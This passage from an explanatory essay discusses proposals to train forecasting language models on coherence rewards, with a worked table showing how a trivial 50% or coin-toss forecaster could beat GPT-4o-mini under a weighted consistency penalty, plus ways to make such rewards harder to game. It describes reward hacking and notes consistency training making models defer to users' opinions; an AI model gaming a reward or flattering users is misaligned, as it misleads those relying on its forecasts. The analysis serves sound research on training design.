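Part of the improvement could also come from the training making overconfident answers less extreme. Arbitrage profit would then fall even if the gaps stayed the same size, because a gap of a given size counts for more near 0% and 100%. Comparing the ten checks separately would help to settle this, since a more cautious model should improve most on Negation, while a model that reasons better should also improve on Cond and CondCond.

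### Proposals to reward coherence

In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose rewards based on related questions but don't test them. They worry that models can too easily earn rewards for forecasts without reasoning well. In mathematics, a model that gives a wrong proof rarely reaches the right answer, but a model that forecasts 100% for no good reason gets the highest possible reward whenever the event happens. After enough training on the same questions, a model's forecasts may drift towards 0% and 100% even if the events were close to coin tosses.

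Lee and colleagues' remedy is to ask about other events with the same causes. A model forecasting a presidential election might also be asked whether a candidate will lead the polls in October, or whether two candidates will form an alliance. They argue that a model with real understanding should give coherent predictions across such questions, while a lucky guesser would get only some right.

In the version they describe, other models would look up what happened and score the extra answers against it. This would mainly reward accuracy on more questions, and it would still require outcomes. Rewarding coherence alone wouldn't solve the problem they describe, because answers of 100% for an event and 0% for its complement are coherent.

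A forecasting tournament run by Metaculus also provides some suggestive evidence. The system that beat the other AI entrants had its model consider related possibilities alongside each question. When asked whether the first quarter of negative growth would come in the autumn, for example, the model also considered the winter and the summer. But the rival systems differed in many other ways, so the result doesn't show how much this step contributed.

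Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a much broader case for training models to be consistent. They point out that standard training scores each answer separately, so it can't penalise a model for giving different answers to the same question when users express different opinions. They propose a function that scores a group of answers together, for example 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they aren't. A developer could use it in three ways:

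- allow only models that satisfy the consistency rule on average
- add the consistency score to the ordinary reward, with a weight that sets how much it matters
- find the nearest set of behaviour that satisfies the rule, and train the model towards it

The last option resembles training a model on ArbitrageForecaster's corrected answers, which Paleka and colleagues suggest as a future experiment. Given their results, training on the Negation corrections would probably make GPT-4o-mini's forecasts worse.

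Pres and colleagues argue that consistency is a practical target because recognising that two answers conflict is often easier than producing a correct one. They present no experiments of their own. They also acknowledge that consistency training can strengthen a fault, citing work in which it made models more likely to defer to users' opinions. Always agreeing with the user is a consistent policy, even if the developer doesn't want it.

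Building in a consistency rule improved predictions in one case. Andrews cites work by Aguiar and Kashaev, who trained a model on artificial shopping data that obeyed the consistency rule for purchases. The model then became substantially better at predicting what consumers would choose. The rule probably helped because real shoppers roughly follow it, so the artificial data contained accurate information about their behavior. The rules of probability, by contrast, hold no matter which events occur, so a forecaster can't learn from them which events are likely.

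### When the test becomes the target

A coherence score may be a good guide to accuracy only if models aren't trained to improve it. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being useful once people use it as a target. A good score may reflect knowledge and careful reasoning in a model that wasn't trained on coherence, but a model rewarded for the score can learn an easier way to get it.

The simplest way to pass most of the coherence checks is to answer 50% to everything, which passes seven of the ten. The table compares GPT-4o-mini's scores before any correction with calculated scores for two imaginary forecasters.

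| Forecaster | Brier score | Negation check | Average over all ten checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.185 | 0.036 | 0.030 |
| Answers 50% to everything | 0.25 | 0 | 0.042 |
| Treats every event as a separate coin toss | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a developer trains a model to minimise its Brier score plus λ times its score on the Negation check. A forecaster that always answers 50% gets 0.25 for any λ, and GPT-4o-mini gets 0.185 + 0.036λ. If λ is more than about 1.8, the training favours answering 50% to every question over GPT-4o-mini's more accurate forecasts.

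Using all ten checks removes this loophole. The constant forecaster fails three of them badly enough that its average is worse than GPT-4o-mini's, so no value of λ makes it score better. But a slightly more sophisticated forecaster can still exploit the reward. It treats events as independent coin tosses, giving each one 50%, two together 25%, and at least one of the two 75%. It passes every check without using any information about the events, and it beats GPT-4o-mini if λ is more than about 2.2.

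These comparisons don't show that training would produce such models. A developer could keep λ small, and a model that starts with useful knowledge may not lose it. Pres and colleagues recommend either combining the consistency reward with an ordinary one or limiting how far training can move the model from its starting point. They also warn that too much emphasis on consistency could make a model rigid in situations that call for different answers.

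Kim and colleagues' self-consistency training reduced the drift in Llama's answers but improved calibration only in some settings, which suggests that the risk is real.

### Making the target harder to game

Researchers have proposed three ways to make a coherence reward harder to exploit. One is to choose checks at random for each question. Paleka and colleagues suggest this mainly because running all ten checks on every question is expensive, but it would also stop a model from specialising in one rule. The coin-toss forecaster would still pass, because forecasts can be consistent without being informative.

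Another option is to have an adversary choose the checks. Paleka and colleagues propose an agent that looks for checks the forecaster is likely to fail, and Andrews suggests a second model that writes new problems based on the forecaster's earlier scores. This would concentrate training on the forecaster's weaknesses. But an adversary that writes its own questions might also learn to write faulty ones, such as a "negation" with a slightly different deadline, which would penalise the forecaster for answering both questions correctly. Building the events from numerical ranges, as Andrews and Sarkar do, avoids this problem.

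Andrews would also use the linear program's score as a single penalty for the whole set of answers, instead of separate checks. A model can't reduce this penalty to zero by satisfying only some of the rules. The set can include several wordings of the same question, so that contradictions between paraphrases count too. Andrews and Sarkar add that this gives an exact reward for a group of answers, which may be less noisy than a reward estimated by another model.

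However, the penalty doesn't show which answer to change. In Andrews and Sarkar's example, a model's answers for two parts of a range added up to less than its answer for the whole. Raising either part or lowering the whole by the same small amount would reduce the penalty equally. Training on this penalty alone would therefore do all three, even if only one answer was wrong. The other eleven answers in the set would have no effect on the penalty until the model had reduced this contradiction.

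None of these methods would penalise a coherent bias, and the papers don't claim that they would. Pres and colleagues describe a similar limit for calibration. In most of their examples, a model's answers can be compared with one another, but teaching a model how often it is right requires checking its answers against the truth.
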